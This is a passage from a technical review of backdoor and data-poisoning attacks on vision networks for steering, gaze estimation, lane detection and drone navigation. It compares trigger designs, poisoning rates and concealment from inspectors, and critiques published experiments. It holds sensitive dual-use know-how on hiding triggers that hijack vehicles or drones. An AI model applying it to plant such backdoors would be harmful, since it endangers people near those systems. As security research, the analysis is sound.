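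A third family works on frequencies. The Fourier transform $F$ rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, each with its own strength. The attacker overwrites a few of these strengths with fixed values and converts the result back to pixels:

$$x' = F^{-1}\big(F(x)\odot(1-M) + V\big)$$

$M$ is 1 for the chosen waves and 0 for the rest, $V$ holds the new values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The visible difference varies between images because it depends on the values that the attacker overwrote, but the network can learn to detect the same few waves every time.

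The attack's success depends on which waves make up the trigger. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, first measured which waves most disturb a cleanly trained image classifier, then used those waves for the trigger. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this attack succeeded 88% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, compared with 54% and 57% for randomly chosen waves. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratio they report, the trigger changes a typical pixel by about one brightness level. They suggest that the network learns such a trigger easily because it already relies on those frequencies.

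In the last family, a second network $g$ generates a new pattern for every image. In the simplest form, the altered image is $x' = x + g(x)$. A pattern made for one image does not work on another, so the backdoored network has to detect whether a pattern fits the image it appears in, which is harder than recognising one recurring signal. These patterns need not be faint. They escape detection mainly because an inspector who searches the dataset for a repeated mark will not find one.

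### Measurements on gaze and head pose

Du and colleagues compared several of these triggers on a network with a continuous output. The network takes a 224 by 224 photograph of a face and estimates the direction of gaze as two angles. Like DroNet, it is a residual network, but it is much larger, with 18 layers. The error is the angle between two gaze directions.

| Attack | Trigger | Clean error | Attack error |
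|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Red square, 20 by 20 pixels | 2.61° | 3.25° |
| "Clean label" | The same red square | 1.82° | 0.72° |
| Warping | Slight distortion of the whole image | 2.32° | 1.31° |
| Per-image pattern | Drawn by a second network | 2.33° | 3.19° |
| No attack | None | 2.35° | |

All four attacks worked. On triggered images, the outputs averaged 14 to 16 degrees from the true gaze direction, so the target must have been roughly that far from it too. An untampered network would therefore have had an attack error of around 15 degrees, and the attacks reduced this to between 0.7 and 3.3 degrees. In further tests, Du and colleagues measured an attack error of 2.94 degrees for a blended overlay and 1.83 degrees for a brightness pattern across the whole image.

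The warp came closer to its target than the red square did, but this doesn't establish that a hidden trigger can be more precise than a visible one, because the attacks also differ in how much they change training. The warping and per-image attacks alter the training procedure itself, while the patch attack only poisons 5% of the data. A data supplier could therefore use the patch attack but not the other two in this form.

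The two attacks with the red square use the same trigger, but their attack errors differ by a factor of more than four. The choice of training images and other details of the attack can therefore matter more than whether a person would notice the trigger. The network also matters. With the warp, the attack error was 2.82 degrees on a deeper residual network and 0.42 degrees on MobileNetV1, a small network designed for phones.

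The "clean label" attack in this experiment is not quite clean-label, because it changes the labels slightly. The attackers chose images whose true gaze direction was already close to the target, then changed the recorded direction to match the target exactly. They also applied a computed perturbation to half of these images. The label changes matter a great deal, although an inspector would hardly notice them.

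For steering networks, published success rates leave open whether a trigger replaces the normal output or only shifts it. Du and colleagues have better evidence on this for gaze and head pose. The last layer of their networks turns a vector of internal features $h$ into each output through fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$y = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha + b$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between $h$ and $w$. When the trigger was present, the variance of this angle across images fell to less than a tenth of its value on clean images, for every attack and both tasks. In the head-pose networks, the length of $h$ also became nearly constant. The output then hardly depends on what the photograph shows, so the trigger replaces the normal estimate. Du and colleagues built their method for detecting backdoors on this clustering.

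### Why a faint wave can beat a stronger ramp

A trigger's visibility to people differs from its visibility to a network, as a small study on the same gaze dataset illustrates. In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Models*, Vidican (2024) compared three brightness patterns at a poisoning rate of about 5%.

| Pattern | Largest change, in levels of 255 | Clean error | Attack error |
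|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp across the image | 15 | 2.04° | 9.97° |
| Rise to the middle, then fall | 20 | 1.75° | 1.60° |
| Fine stripes | 5 | 1.74° | 0.44° |

The stripes had the smallest change per pixel and by far the lowest attack error. The size of the network's filters probably explains this. The first layer of a standard 18-layer residual network uses filters seven pixels wide. Across seven pixels, the ramp changes brightness by less than half a level, so it barely changes a single filter's response. To detect the ramp, the network would have to compare distant parts of the picture, and ordinary lighting produces similar gradients. The stripes repeat about every 2.2 pixels, so several fit inside one filter.

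A stronger ramp of about 23 levels did work, bringing the attack error down to roughly the network's clean error. The stripes were also not perfectly hidden, since Vidican could see them as scan lines after zooming in.

### From an image file to a moving camera

In all these experiments, the researchers added the trigger to a stored image and passed the result to the network. In a vehicle, the camera adds noise, and the software may crop, shrink and compress each frame before passing it to the network. Each step affects a faint pattern differently.

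Compression is the best documented of these. Hammoud and Ghanem found that their attack's success fell to almost zero after 20% JPEG compression. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and an invisible trigger consists of much the same kind of detail. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, also disabled the trigger almost completely.

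An attacker can prepare for compression by including compressed copies of the poisoned images in training. When Hammoud and Ghanem did this, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time beyond 25% compression, by which point ordinary accuracy had dropped by 10%. However, this makes the trigger harder to learn when few images are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training with compressed copies cut the success rate on uncompressed images from 72% to 18% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, but only from 99% to 96% at a rate of 1%.

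The effect of shrinking can be calculated for the fine stripes. If software halves the resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels, stripes with a strength of 5 levels and 100 cycles across 224 pixels keep only

$$5 \times \cos\!\left(\frac{100\,\pi}{224}\right) \approx 0.84$$

levels, less than one step of brightness. If the software simply drops every second pixel, the strength survives but the stripes become about four times as wide, measured in pixels, and the network may not recognise them. A warp shrinks with the picture, so a displacement of four pixels in a frame 1,600 pixels wide becomes half a pixel in DroNet's 200-pixel input. A slow ramp passes through almost unchanged, but it is also the pattern that the gaze network found hardest to learn.

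A hidden trigger can survive cropping better than a visible patch. If the software cuts away the sky, it removes a patch in the upper corner, but stripes or a warp across the whole frame remain in the rest of the image. Random camera noise may also disrupt a hidden trigger less than expected, because it averages out when a network combines evidence from thousands of pixels. These points about shrinking, cropping and noise are inferences from how the patterns work, and a network trained under real conditions could behave differently.

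The attacker must also get the pattern into the picture. A sign placed in the scene cannot warp the camera's whole view or change one of its frequencies, so the attacker would have to alter the frames inside the vehicle or place something in front of the lens. Changing the frames just before they enter the network avoids all the losses from processing, but an attacker with that much access may be able to change the steering command directly. Processing can also interfere with data poisoning. If the recording software compresses the poisoned frames before training, the network may never receive the attacker's pattern.

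### Mud and traffic cones

A trigger can look natural without being faint. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used small patches of mud and traffic cones as triggers in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. Lane detection differs from end-to-end driving, but it also uses road images from a vehicle's camera, and a controller may steer by the result.

Their method, DBALD, first finds the part of the road where a change would most affect a cleanly trained network of the same design as the victim's. It measures this for each pixel by how strongly the loss $L$ responds to that pixel's values:

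$$H(i,j) = \sum_{k} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right|$$

where $k$ runs over the colour channels. A diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, then paints the mud or cone into a square of 40 by 40 pixels at that spot. Two extra terms keep it from distorting nearby lane markings and vehicles. The attackers also alter the lane annotations, so this is not a clean-label attack. Depending on the variant, the lanes disappear, move 60 pixels sideways or rotate by 9 degrees.

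Liao and colleagues tested four networks at a poisoning rate of 10%. LaneATT and ADNet start from candidate lines and adjust them, while SCNN and RESA classify every pixel. The comparison attack put a 30-by-30-pixel white square in the bottom-right corner. The table shows average success rates over the attack variants tested on two datasets, CULane (mostly urban scenes) and TuSimple (highways).

| Network | White square, CULane | Mud, CULane | White square, TuSimple | Mud, TuSimple |
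|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 46.7% | 76.4% | 60.6% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 55.3% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 66.9% | 70.7% | 63.8% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 66.3% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 95.4% |

The mud trigger worked better in every case, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. The lower success rates on CULane partly reflect how hard that dataset is. After poisoning, LaneATT placed 74.20% of lane points correctly on clean CULane images, and the sideways attack succeeded at a rate of 74.19%. A trigger is unlikely to place lane points more reliably than the network does in ordinary scenes, so this attack was about as strong as it could be. ADNet had a clean accuracy of 82% but a success rate of 68% on the same attack, so it was somewhat resistant.

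Some of the other rates probably include successes that the backdoor did not cause. A lane point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of its reference position, which for these attacks is presumably the altered one. When a lane that runs straight up the image rotates by 9 degrees, points less than about 126 pixels above the pivot move by less than 20 pixels, so an untampered network would already score on them. The disappearance attack would also sometimes succeed without a backdoor, because lane detectors miss some lanes. The 60-pixel shift, which exceeds the 20-pixel tolerance, is the most trustworthy of the three measures.

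Position matters less than the design of DBALD might suggest. Liao and colleagues also trained LaneATT and RESA with randomly placed mud, which separates the effect of position from that of the trigger itself. The results are averages over the three attacks on CULane.

| Trigger | LaneATT | RESA |
|---|---|---|
| White square in the corner | 46.7% | 66.3% |
| Mud, random position | 73.2% | 67.3% |
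| Mud, most sensitive position | 76.4% | 73.4% |

Choosing where to place the mud region, rather than placing it at random, added about three percentage points on LaneATT and six on RESA. On LaneATT, the randomly placed mud already had nearly all of the advantage over the white square. The mud region is larger than the square and differs in texture and location, so any of these differences could be responsible. On RESA, most of the advantage came from the position.

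Trigger size mattered much more here than in the racing game that Kalra and colleagues studied. The sideways attack's success rate on LaneATT fell from 74% with a 40-pixel region to 32% with a 10-pixel one. The mud varies from scene to scene and sits among other road textures, while the patch in the game was always identical. A 10-pixel mark also loses most of its pixels if the lane detector shrinks the image first.

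The triggers kept much of their effect when they were real objects photographed by a camera. Liao and colleagues photographed cones on four closed roads by day and night, and the attack on LaneATT had a success rate of 57% on 100 pictures. The rate was 62% on 50 pictures of real mud. Adding artificial rain, blur or occlusion to the cone pictures lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%. Because the network had learned only from triggers painted into images, these results are fairly strong evidence that a natural-looking trigger can still work when a real camera photographs it.

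Ordinary objects can resemble a natural-looking trigger, as real cones do at roadworks. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 clean images and nothing resembling the mud. They kept their triggers visually distinct from such everyday patterns and reported a false-positive rate of 8.2% on TuSimple.

It is less certain how well the triggers would escape a human inspector. A vision-language model asked to find anomalies flagged 6% of the cone images and 3% of the mud images. Software that searches for traces of image generation flagged 2.7% of the mud images on CULane, but it flagged only 2.6% of the CULane images with a plain white square, which any person would spot. Such low detection rates are therefore weak evidence of what people would notice.

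### What concealment costs in poisoned data and error

A fainter trigger does not always need more poisoned data. In Hammoud and Ghanem's comparison on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, their frequency trigger changed pixels less on average than the warp did, yet the network learned it from fewer poisoned examples.

| Poisoning rate | Frequency trigger | Warp |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.4% | 32.9% |
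| 5% | 99.9% | 88.2% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 97.0% |

A trigger's success seems to depend on how easily the network's filters can detect it, as with the stripes and the ramp. The warp's results at 3% also suggest why attackers who use it often want to control training.

A hidden trigger appears to need a minimum amount of poisoned data to work. With an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the frequency attack succeeded 1.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and 72% at 0.2%. On ImageNet, the jump came between 0.5% and 1%. German traffic signs, the dataset closest to driving, were easier to attack, with 71% success at 0.1% and 98% at 0.4%. The natural-looking mud on lane images had no such sharp threshold in the range tested. Its success on LaneATT was already 64% at a poisoning rate of 1% and levelled off at about 74%.

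In all of these cases, a network's error on clean images is little help in detecting the backdoor. The classifiers' accuracy usually stayed within half a percentage point of the untampered network's, and the backdoored gaze networks had clean errors both above and below the unattacked network's 2.35 degrees. The poisoned head-pose networks in Gulyás (2025), *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, had clean errors of around 6 degrees, compared with 2.74 for the unpoisoned one. These figures are not directly comparable, because the unpoisoned network was tested on a random fifth of the images and the poisoned ones on separate folders, which is probably a harder test.

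Leaving the labels correct weakens the attack far more than making the trigger faint does. Vidican added stripes with a strength of 10 levels to 1,068 face images whose gaze angles were within about 3 degrees of the target. The attack error was 10.22 degrees with the true labels and 2.56 degrees with the labels changed to the exact target. In the same kind of test, a ramp that the network failed to learn gave an error of 15.22 degrees, so the attack with true labels reduced the error by only about a third.

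Such a small change in the labels probably matters because giving every striped image exactly the same label makes the stripes the only reliable clue to that label. True labels near the target still vary with the position of the eyes, so the network can keep using the eyes and ignore the stripes. A clean-label attack on steering would face the same difficulty.

Results for head pose support the same conclusion. Gulyás counted an attack as successful when the network predicted all three head angles to be within 10 degrees of straight ahead. In 27% of the images, the head was already in that range. Adding a strong ramp to all of those images while keeping their labels correct gave a success rate of only 54%. When the labels were changed, poisoning 10% of the training set was enough for a 100% success rate.

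The trigger can also be fainter in training than in use. Gulyás trained a clean-label network with a ramp of 20 levels, and it responded to that ramp 46% of the time and to a ramp of 70 levels 87% of the time. Part of the increase may come from the stronger ramp disturbing the network regardless of any backdoor. Testing a control model would show whether it does. If the effect holds for steering networks, an attacker could hide a pattern in the training data that is too faint for an inspector to notice, then show the camera a plainly visible version.

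## What has been shown for drone navigation networks?

There is much less evidence on backdoors in drone navigation networks than on backdoors in networks for cars. The best-documented experiment attacked a classifier of landing-pad images and tested it only on stored pictures. The classifier's accuracy fell when the trigger was present, but this doesn't show how often the trigger worked or how much of the fall came from a backdoor. For DroNet, which outputs a steering value and a collision probability, one can infer from the published design what a trigger could do, but an actual attack might behave differently.

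### How flying changes the problem

A car's camera stays at a nearly constant height, while a drone may see the same trigger from many heights and angles. For a small flat mark on the road, the apparent height in the image is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{h}{d^2 + h^2}$$

where $h$ is the camera's height and $d$ the horizontal distance to the mark. At a distance of 10 metres, the mark looks about 2.7 times as tall from 5 metres up as from 1.5 metres, a typical height for a camera on a ground vehicle. A drone directly above a landing pad sees the mark undistorted, but possibly at any rotation, and its width doubles each time the drone halves its altitude. A quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) also tilts to accelerate, which shifts the whole picture unless the camera is stabilised.

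DroNet still flies fairly well when its altitude changes. Loquercio and colleagues flew it around the same curve at two heights, and before stopping it covered an average of 52 metres at its usual height and 45 metres at a height of 5 metres. They found that its steering relies mainly on line-like patterns, and the edge of a road still looks like a line from above. A small patch's appearance changes more with height, so a backdoor learned from street-level pictures might fail at altitude even though the drone still flew well, unless the training data showed the trigger at many sizes and angles.

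DroNet controls only forward speed and heading, so a backdoor in it could not directly make the drone climb or dive. Some newer networks also control thrust. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) describes a network that turns depth images and the drone's own state into thrust and heading commands. It completed 20 real flights covering 589 metres without a collision. A hovering drone whose thrust dropped by 15% would fall 5 metres in about 2.6 seconds if nothing corrected it. This network can correct a thrust mismatch of that size, but a backdoor could corrupt the commands that make the correction. The trigger would probably have to be something other than a flat printed patch, which is at the same depth as the wall behind it and would hardly show in an accurate depth image.

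The first DroNet flights avoided the limit that small onboard computers place on network size by sending the drone's pictures over Wi-Fi to a laptop, which ran the network and returned commands. An attacker who can tamper with that wireless link could paste a trigger into the pictures. *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) later moved the computation onto a very small drone. With onboard processing, the attacker has to place the trigger in the scene or break into the drone's computer.

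### Turning, hiding an obstacle and stopping

Suppose a trigger forces DroNet's steering output $s$ to 1, the end of its range. The controller turns this value into a yaw angle $\theta$, a rotation about the vertical axis, and smooths it over successive frames:

$$\theta_k = 0.5\,\theta_{k-1} + 0.5\,\frac{\pi}{2}\,s_k$$

If the commanded angle starts at straight ahead, it reaches 45 degrees after one frame, 67.5 after two and about 84 after four. At DroNet's 20 frames per second, four frames take a fifth of a second, although the drone itself turns more slowly. As it turns, a trigger fixed in the scene leaves the camera's view, so this attack tends to stop. The drone may then be facing a wall, but the collision output should still slow it down if the trigger has not affected that output.

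To hide an obstacle, the trigger must keep the collision probability $p$ near 0 as the obstacle fills more of the picture. The obstacle may also block the camera's view of the trigger. A false alarm seems easier to cause, since the network only has to treat the trigger as one more kind of obstacle. It can also last longer than a turn, because a drone that stops in front of the trigger keeps it in view and could hover there until somebody intervenes or the battery runs low.

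The same success rate has different consequences for these two attacks. DroNet's speed rule is linear, so over a long run of frames the average commanded speed is

$$\bar v = (1-\bar p)\,V_{\max}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average collision probability. If a trigger hides a wall on 80% of frames and the network outputs 1 on the rest, the drone still approaches at an average of 80% of top speed. If a false alarm works on 80% of frames and the network outputs 0 on the rest, the drone creeps forward at 20% of top speed. Occasional misses barely weaken the first attack but prevent the second from stopping the drone completely.

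A trigger aimed at one output could easily disturb the other, because both depend on the same features. If $h$ now stands for the vector of features from the last shared layer, the outputs are

$$s = w_s\cdot h + b_s, \qquad p = \sigma(w_c\cdot h + b_c)$$

where $w_s$, $w_c$, $b_s$ and $b_c$ are learned constants and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the trigger changes the features by $\Delta h$, steering changes by $w_s\cdot\Delta h$ and the number inside $\sigma$ changes by $w_c\cdot\Delta h$. A backdoor that affects only steering needs the second product to be close to zero. If it were 2 instead, a collision probability of 0.05 would rise to 0.28, and the drone's speed would settle at 72% of maximum instead of 95%.

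DroNet's training data would not prevent this side effect. The car images have no collision labels, so poisoning them does not train the network to produce a particular collision output when the trigger is present. An attacker who wanted a sharp turn at full speed would probably have to poison the images with collision labels too. Measuring only the attacked output would miss part of the trigger's effect on flight.

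DroNet's training method might help an attacker. In each pass through the data, Loquercio and colleagues trained on the images with the largest errors, gradually reducing how many they kept. Poisoned images with false labels would have large errors until the network learned the trigger, so this selection would favour them. If 5% of all images were poisoned and training kept the half with the largest errors, including every poisoned image, 10% of the selected images would be poisoned. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on DroNet.

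Small image changes can greatly alter the outputs of an untampered DroNet. Marcello (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, summarises 2022 experiments by Tian and colleagues. Their faster method computes how strongly each pixel affects the two outputs and changes the most influential pixels. It could move the collision probability from 0 to 1 with changes that were hard to see. A slower method searches for the smallest image change that moves the outputs by a chosen distance. It succeeded on 100% of images for a distance of 0.1 and on 89.15% for a distance of 1.

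These percentages are not comparable with a backdoor's success rate, because the distance combines steering and collision, and a large enough change in any direction counts, even one that makes the drone stop safely. The methods also compute a new pattern for every picture. On a workstation with four graphics processors, each pattern took about 0.1 seconds with the faster method and 7.4 seconds with the slower one, while DroNet needs a new frame every 0.05 seconds. A fixed backdoor trigger would avoid this delay.

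### The landing-pad experiment

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tested a backdoor on more than 5,000 images from videos of a custom-built aircraft's flights over landing pads. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They added a 5×5 chessboard trigger to 30% of the training images and gave those images false labels. They had also tried 10×10 and 15×15 boards, but chose the 5×5 one because it caused misclassifications while being hard to notice. The trained network classified 96.4% of clean images correctly and 73.3% of triggered ones.

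Ahmari and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image classifier, with new final layers, although they say they assessed "the DroNet framework". Their network has 15,241,025 parameters, nearly 50 times as many as DroNet. That is exactly the total for VGG16's convolutional layers plus a hidden layer of 1,024 units and a single output unit, so the network almost certainly sorts each image into one of two classes. VGG16 can be trained for DroNet's task, since Loquercio and colleagues trained a version of it to predict steering and collision. But Ahmari and colleagues' landing-pad network predicts neither, so its result can't show how a trigger would affect DroNet's outputs.

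Ahmari's *Evaluating Trojan Attack Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Landing Systems for Urban Air Mobility* reports the same two accuracies and dataset size but describes the network as DroNet. The two accounts apparently report the same experiment, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

The drop of 23.1 percentage points is compatible with almost any attack success rate. Ahmari and colleagues don't report that rate or say how many test images belonged to each class. The class counts matter because if the attacker's target is "unsafe", for example, a triggered image that really is unsafe still counts as correct. It is also unclear whether every image in the triggered test set had the trigger. The table shows how much the attack success rate depends on these details, assuming that the trigger caused every error on triggered images and that images already in the target class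 stayed correct.

| Assumed make-up of the "triggered" test set | Attack success rate implied by 73.3% accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images have the trigger, none already in the target class | 27% |
| All images have the trigger, half already in the target class | 53% |
| All images have the trigger, 73% already in the target class | 100% |
| 30% have the trigger, none of these already in the target class | 81% |

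The last row uses the 96.4% clean accuracy for the images without a trigger. The published result could therefore come from an attack that works about a quarter of the time or from one that always works.

The experiment also lacks a cleanly trained control model, so some of the drop may not be due to a backdoor. Landing pads often have bold, high-contrast markings, and a chessboard on top of them could confuse a network that had never seen it. How likely this is depends on the board's size. If "5×5" means pixels, the board covers only 25 of the image's 50,176 pixels and is unlikely to have a large effect on a clean network. If it means five squares by five, the board could cover much more of the pad. Without a control, it is also unclear whether the poisoning reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

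Showing the triggers to a clean network as a control might well have supported Ahmari and colleagues. *BAFFLE* (2022) poisoned the recorded data from which simulated robots and cars learned to act, then showed the triggers to both poisoned and clean agents. The performance of the poisoned agents fell by 27.4% on average, while that of the clean agents fell by 3.3% on average and by 1.3% in the driving task. If the landing-pad network behaved similarly, most of its drop would come from the backdoor. However, the clean agents' drop varied between tasks, apparently with the relative size of the trigger, so one can't simply use the *BAFFLE* figures to correct the landing-pad result.

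A backdoor that works perfectly on stored images might still fail during a landing, because the trigger's size in the image changes with altitude. If the chessboard is five pixels wide and the camera's 224-pixel image covers 10 metres of ground, a real board would be about 22 centimetres across. From twice the altitude, it would appear only two or three pixels wide and its squares would blur into grey. From half the altitude, it would appear ten pixels wide. The stored test images include different angles and lighting, but Ahmari and colleagues report no results by altitude and no test with a real board on a landing pad.

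*Trojan Attack and Defense for Deep Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Mynuddin, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier article, covers both an attack on drone navigation networks and a defence. It shares four authors with the landing-pad paper, which credits it with using custom datasets to reveal backdoor behaviour in drone navigation. That summary names no network or trigger and gives no success rate or clean accuracy, so the numerical comparison with cars has to use the landing-pad study.

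### Attacks on moving robots and real drones

The closest well-documented test of a backdoor on a moving robot took place on the ground. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a robot used a camera and a laser scanner to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The attackers trained its network in a simulator together with an image generator that produced the triggers. They then placed a printed trigger along the real robot's route, intended to make the robot turn left or right, go straight or stop. These commands have close counterparts in flight because DroNet also moves a drone in two dimensions. The trigger covered 16 by 16 pixels of an 84-by-84-pixel picture, about 3.6% of the area, making it far larger than a five-pixel chessboard in a landing-pad image.

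Researchers have shown more convincingly that a printed pattern can control a drone in the air, but with a different kind of attack. *FlyTrap* (2025) targets drones that follow a person by camera, using umbrellas printed with computed patterns to draw them close enough to capture or crash. When the attackers knew the tracking network, the attack succeeded in all of their physical tests. They also captured or crashed commercial drones whose networks they didn't know, in trials with the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. These results show that a drone's camera can pick up a printed pattern well enough for an attack to work as the distance changes, which a physical backdoor trigger would also require. They don't show how easily a backdoor can be planted, because nobody had tampered with the training of these networks.

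*SSD* (2025) uses the word "backdoor" in a different sense. It describes a "state-based stealthy backdoor attack" that feeds a drone false satellite positions and velocities to push it as far as possible off its route while keeping the error signal below the level that would raise an alarm. The attack involves no camera network and no behaviour learned from poisoned data, so it is not evidence about vision-based backdoors.

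The gap between drone and car research is clearest in the basic measurements. The racing-game experiment by Kalra and colleagues included a success rate, a base rate and a test in which the poisoned network drove. The landing-pad study used about 13 times their poisoning rate but has no equivalent of these measurements. It also gives results for only one poisoning rate, whereas *BadDreamer*, a recent driving paper, compared rates of 2.5% and 5% with an unpoisoned baseline and found that the attack grew substantially stronger with more poisoned data.

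## Which architectures are more vulnerable, and by how much?

No reliable ranking yet shows which steering or drone networks learn backdoors most easily. A short search found no study that trained several of them, such as PilotNet, DroNet and a recurrent or transformer variant, on the same poisoned images and compared visible with invisible triggers. Related tasks offer better comparisons. When attackers poisoned four lane detectors with the same images, the trigger turned the detected lane by between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees. Image classifiers differ more, and some attacks that usually work on one network almost never work on another. But the ranking changes with the trigger and with how the attacker treats the labels, so each difference applies to the particular networks and attack tested.

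Most driving studies attack a single network. *BadDreamer* tests one open-source system and does not claim that the attack generalises to all similar architectures. Ahmari and colleagues report accuracies for one landing-pad classifier. Most of the earlier driving-related backdoor studies listed in Cao and colleagues' 2022 survey attack traffic-sign classifiers.

### How the measurement can produce a ranking

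Architectures can't be reliably ranked by comparing results from separate papers because the success criteria differ too much. Costales and colleagues counted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the target as a success, while the racing network that Kalra and colleagues attacked only had to pick one of five actions.

Even a shared success criterion can mislead if one network is generally less precise. Suppose networks A and B learn the same backdoor, and each misses the attacker's target by about as much as it normally misses the correct steering angle. If the misses follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the success rate at tolerance $\tau$ is

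$$\text{ASR}_\tau = 2\,\Phi(\tau/\sigma) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With invented values of 0.05 rad for A's $\sigma$ and 0.15 rad for B's, the results are as follows.

| Tolerance | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 rad | 68% | 26% |
| 0.1 rad | 95% | 50% |
| 0.52 rad (30 degrees) | 100% | 99.9% |

At 0.1 rad, A looks almost twice as vulnerable as B, although the only difference between them is that B drives worse. At 30 degrees the gap disappears. If one paper tested A at 0.1 rad and another tested B at 30 degrees, a reader who compared only the headline figures would wrongly conclude that B is slightly more vulnerable.

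### Four lane detectors and one poisoned dataset

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* comes closest to the missing comparison. The trigger is two traffic cones placed close together near the lane boundary, one upright and one on its side. The researchers added it to 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in the TuSimple highway dataset (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew the lane annotations in those images to lead into the neighbouring lane. They trained four detectors on the poisoned data, each with its default settings.

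The detectors differ mainly in how they represent a lane. SCNN classifies pixels and LaneATT adjusts candidate lines, as in the experiments by Liao and colleagues. UltraFast divides the image into rows and picks the most likely boundary position in each row, while PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve. The table shows the average angle between the true and predicted directions of travel on 50 images with the cones.

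| Network | No poisoning | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images | Average of five poisoning levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 24.0° |

The first column is a control, which many attack studies lack. The cones alone barely affected an unpoisoned network, so nearly all of the rotation comes from the backdoor. On images without cones, the poisoned networks were about as accurate as the unpoisoned ones.

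The study doesn't explain UltraFast's smaller rotation. Differences in clean error can't account for it. PolyLaneNet has the largest clean error of the four, 3.1 degrees, which might inflate its angle, but subtracting all of that still leaves a rotation of 20.9 degrees, more than UltraFast's 18.5. The number of poisoned images is a more promising explanation. Increasing it from 20 to 100 added 5 degrees to UltraFast's rotation but at most 2.3 degrees to any other network's, and narrowed UltraFast's gap with SCNN from 6.5 to 3.8 degrees. UltraFast may need more examples to learn this trigger, in which case the gap would continue to close at higher poisoning rates.

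The order of vulnerability changes in another attack from the same study, which leaves the annotations visibly correct. This attack exploits the software that shrinks each picture before training. For example, the attackers alter a full-size picture of a right-hand bend so slightly that a person still sees the same bend, but the shrunken version shows a left-hand bend with cones. The network then learns to associate the cones with the wrong direction. The table compares the rotations in the two attacks.

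| Network | Redrawn annotations | Left bend read as right | Right bend read as left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 23.1° | 26.8° | 34.9° |
| LaneATT | 25.7° | 21.3° | 22.4° |
| UltraFast | 18.5° | 30.3° | 23.3° |
| PolyLaneNet | 24.0° | 21.5° | 21.3° |

When the attack turned left bends into right ones, UltraFast went from the smallest rotation to the largest, and LaneATT went from the largest to the smallest. A fixed property that made UltraFast generally resistant would not produce this reversal. The second attack compares the networks less evenly because its disguise has to match how each network's software shrinks pictures, and UltraFast uses a different shrinking function from the other three. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how well the hidden picture emerged after shrinking.

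The lane-detection experiments by Liao and colleagues found a similar reversal depending on the trigger. On CULane, LaneATT was the hardest of their four networks to attack with a white square and the easiest with a patch of mud.

The two-cone study also claims a success rate of about 96% in its introduction, without breaking it down by network. Its appendix plots success rates computed the conventional way, which were very low for all four networks. The study attributes this to the conventional formula covering every lane in the picture, while the trigger moves only the boundaries of the car's own lane.

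### Does a larger network learn triggers more easily?

Some networks may be more vulnerable than others because they differ in capacity, meaning how much a network can store in its weights. In the largest comparison of this kind, *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored image classifiers, repeating each setting five times. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012, and three deeper networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. They varied the size, position and colour of the visible trigger, a coloured square, and used poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%.

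VGG-19 was usually the easiest to attack, especially with little poisoned data, and AlexNet was the hardest. Abad and colleagues note that VGG-19 has the most neurons of the four networks and suggest that larger networks can memorise a pattern even from a very small part of the data. They doubt that AlexNet's smaller capacity fully explains its resistance. They suggest, though they aren't certain, that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some units at each step, also contributes. In AlexNet, dropout acts on the output of the last convolutional layer, where it could interrupt the signal from a small patch, while in VGG-19 it acts only on later units.

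An experiment with an invisible trigger also seems to support the capacity explanation. In *Securing AI Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, Ahmadi, Chen and Lin (2024) used steganography to hide a picture of a stop sign in photographs of German traffic signs. They stored the picture in the last three bits of each colour value, which changes the value by at most 7 out of 255. They poisoned less than 2% of the data and tested three networks at two image sizes, varying the size of the hidden picture.

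| Network | Success on 100-pixel images | Success on 224-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, four convolutional layers | 61–81% | 90–93% |
| VGG-16 | 90–94% | 94–96% |
| ResNet-50 | 88–96% | 98% |

On small images, the shallow network learned the trigger much less reliably than the other two. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to learn.

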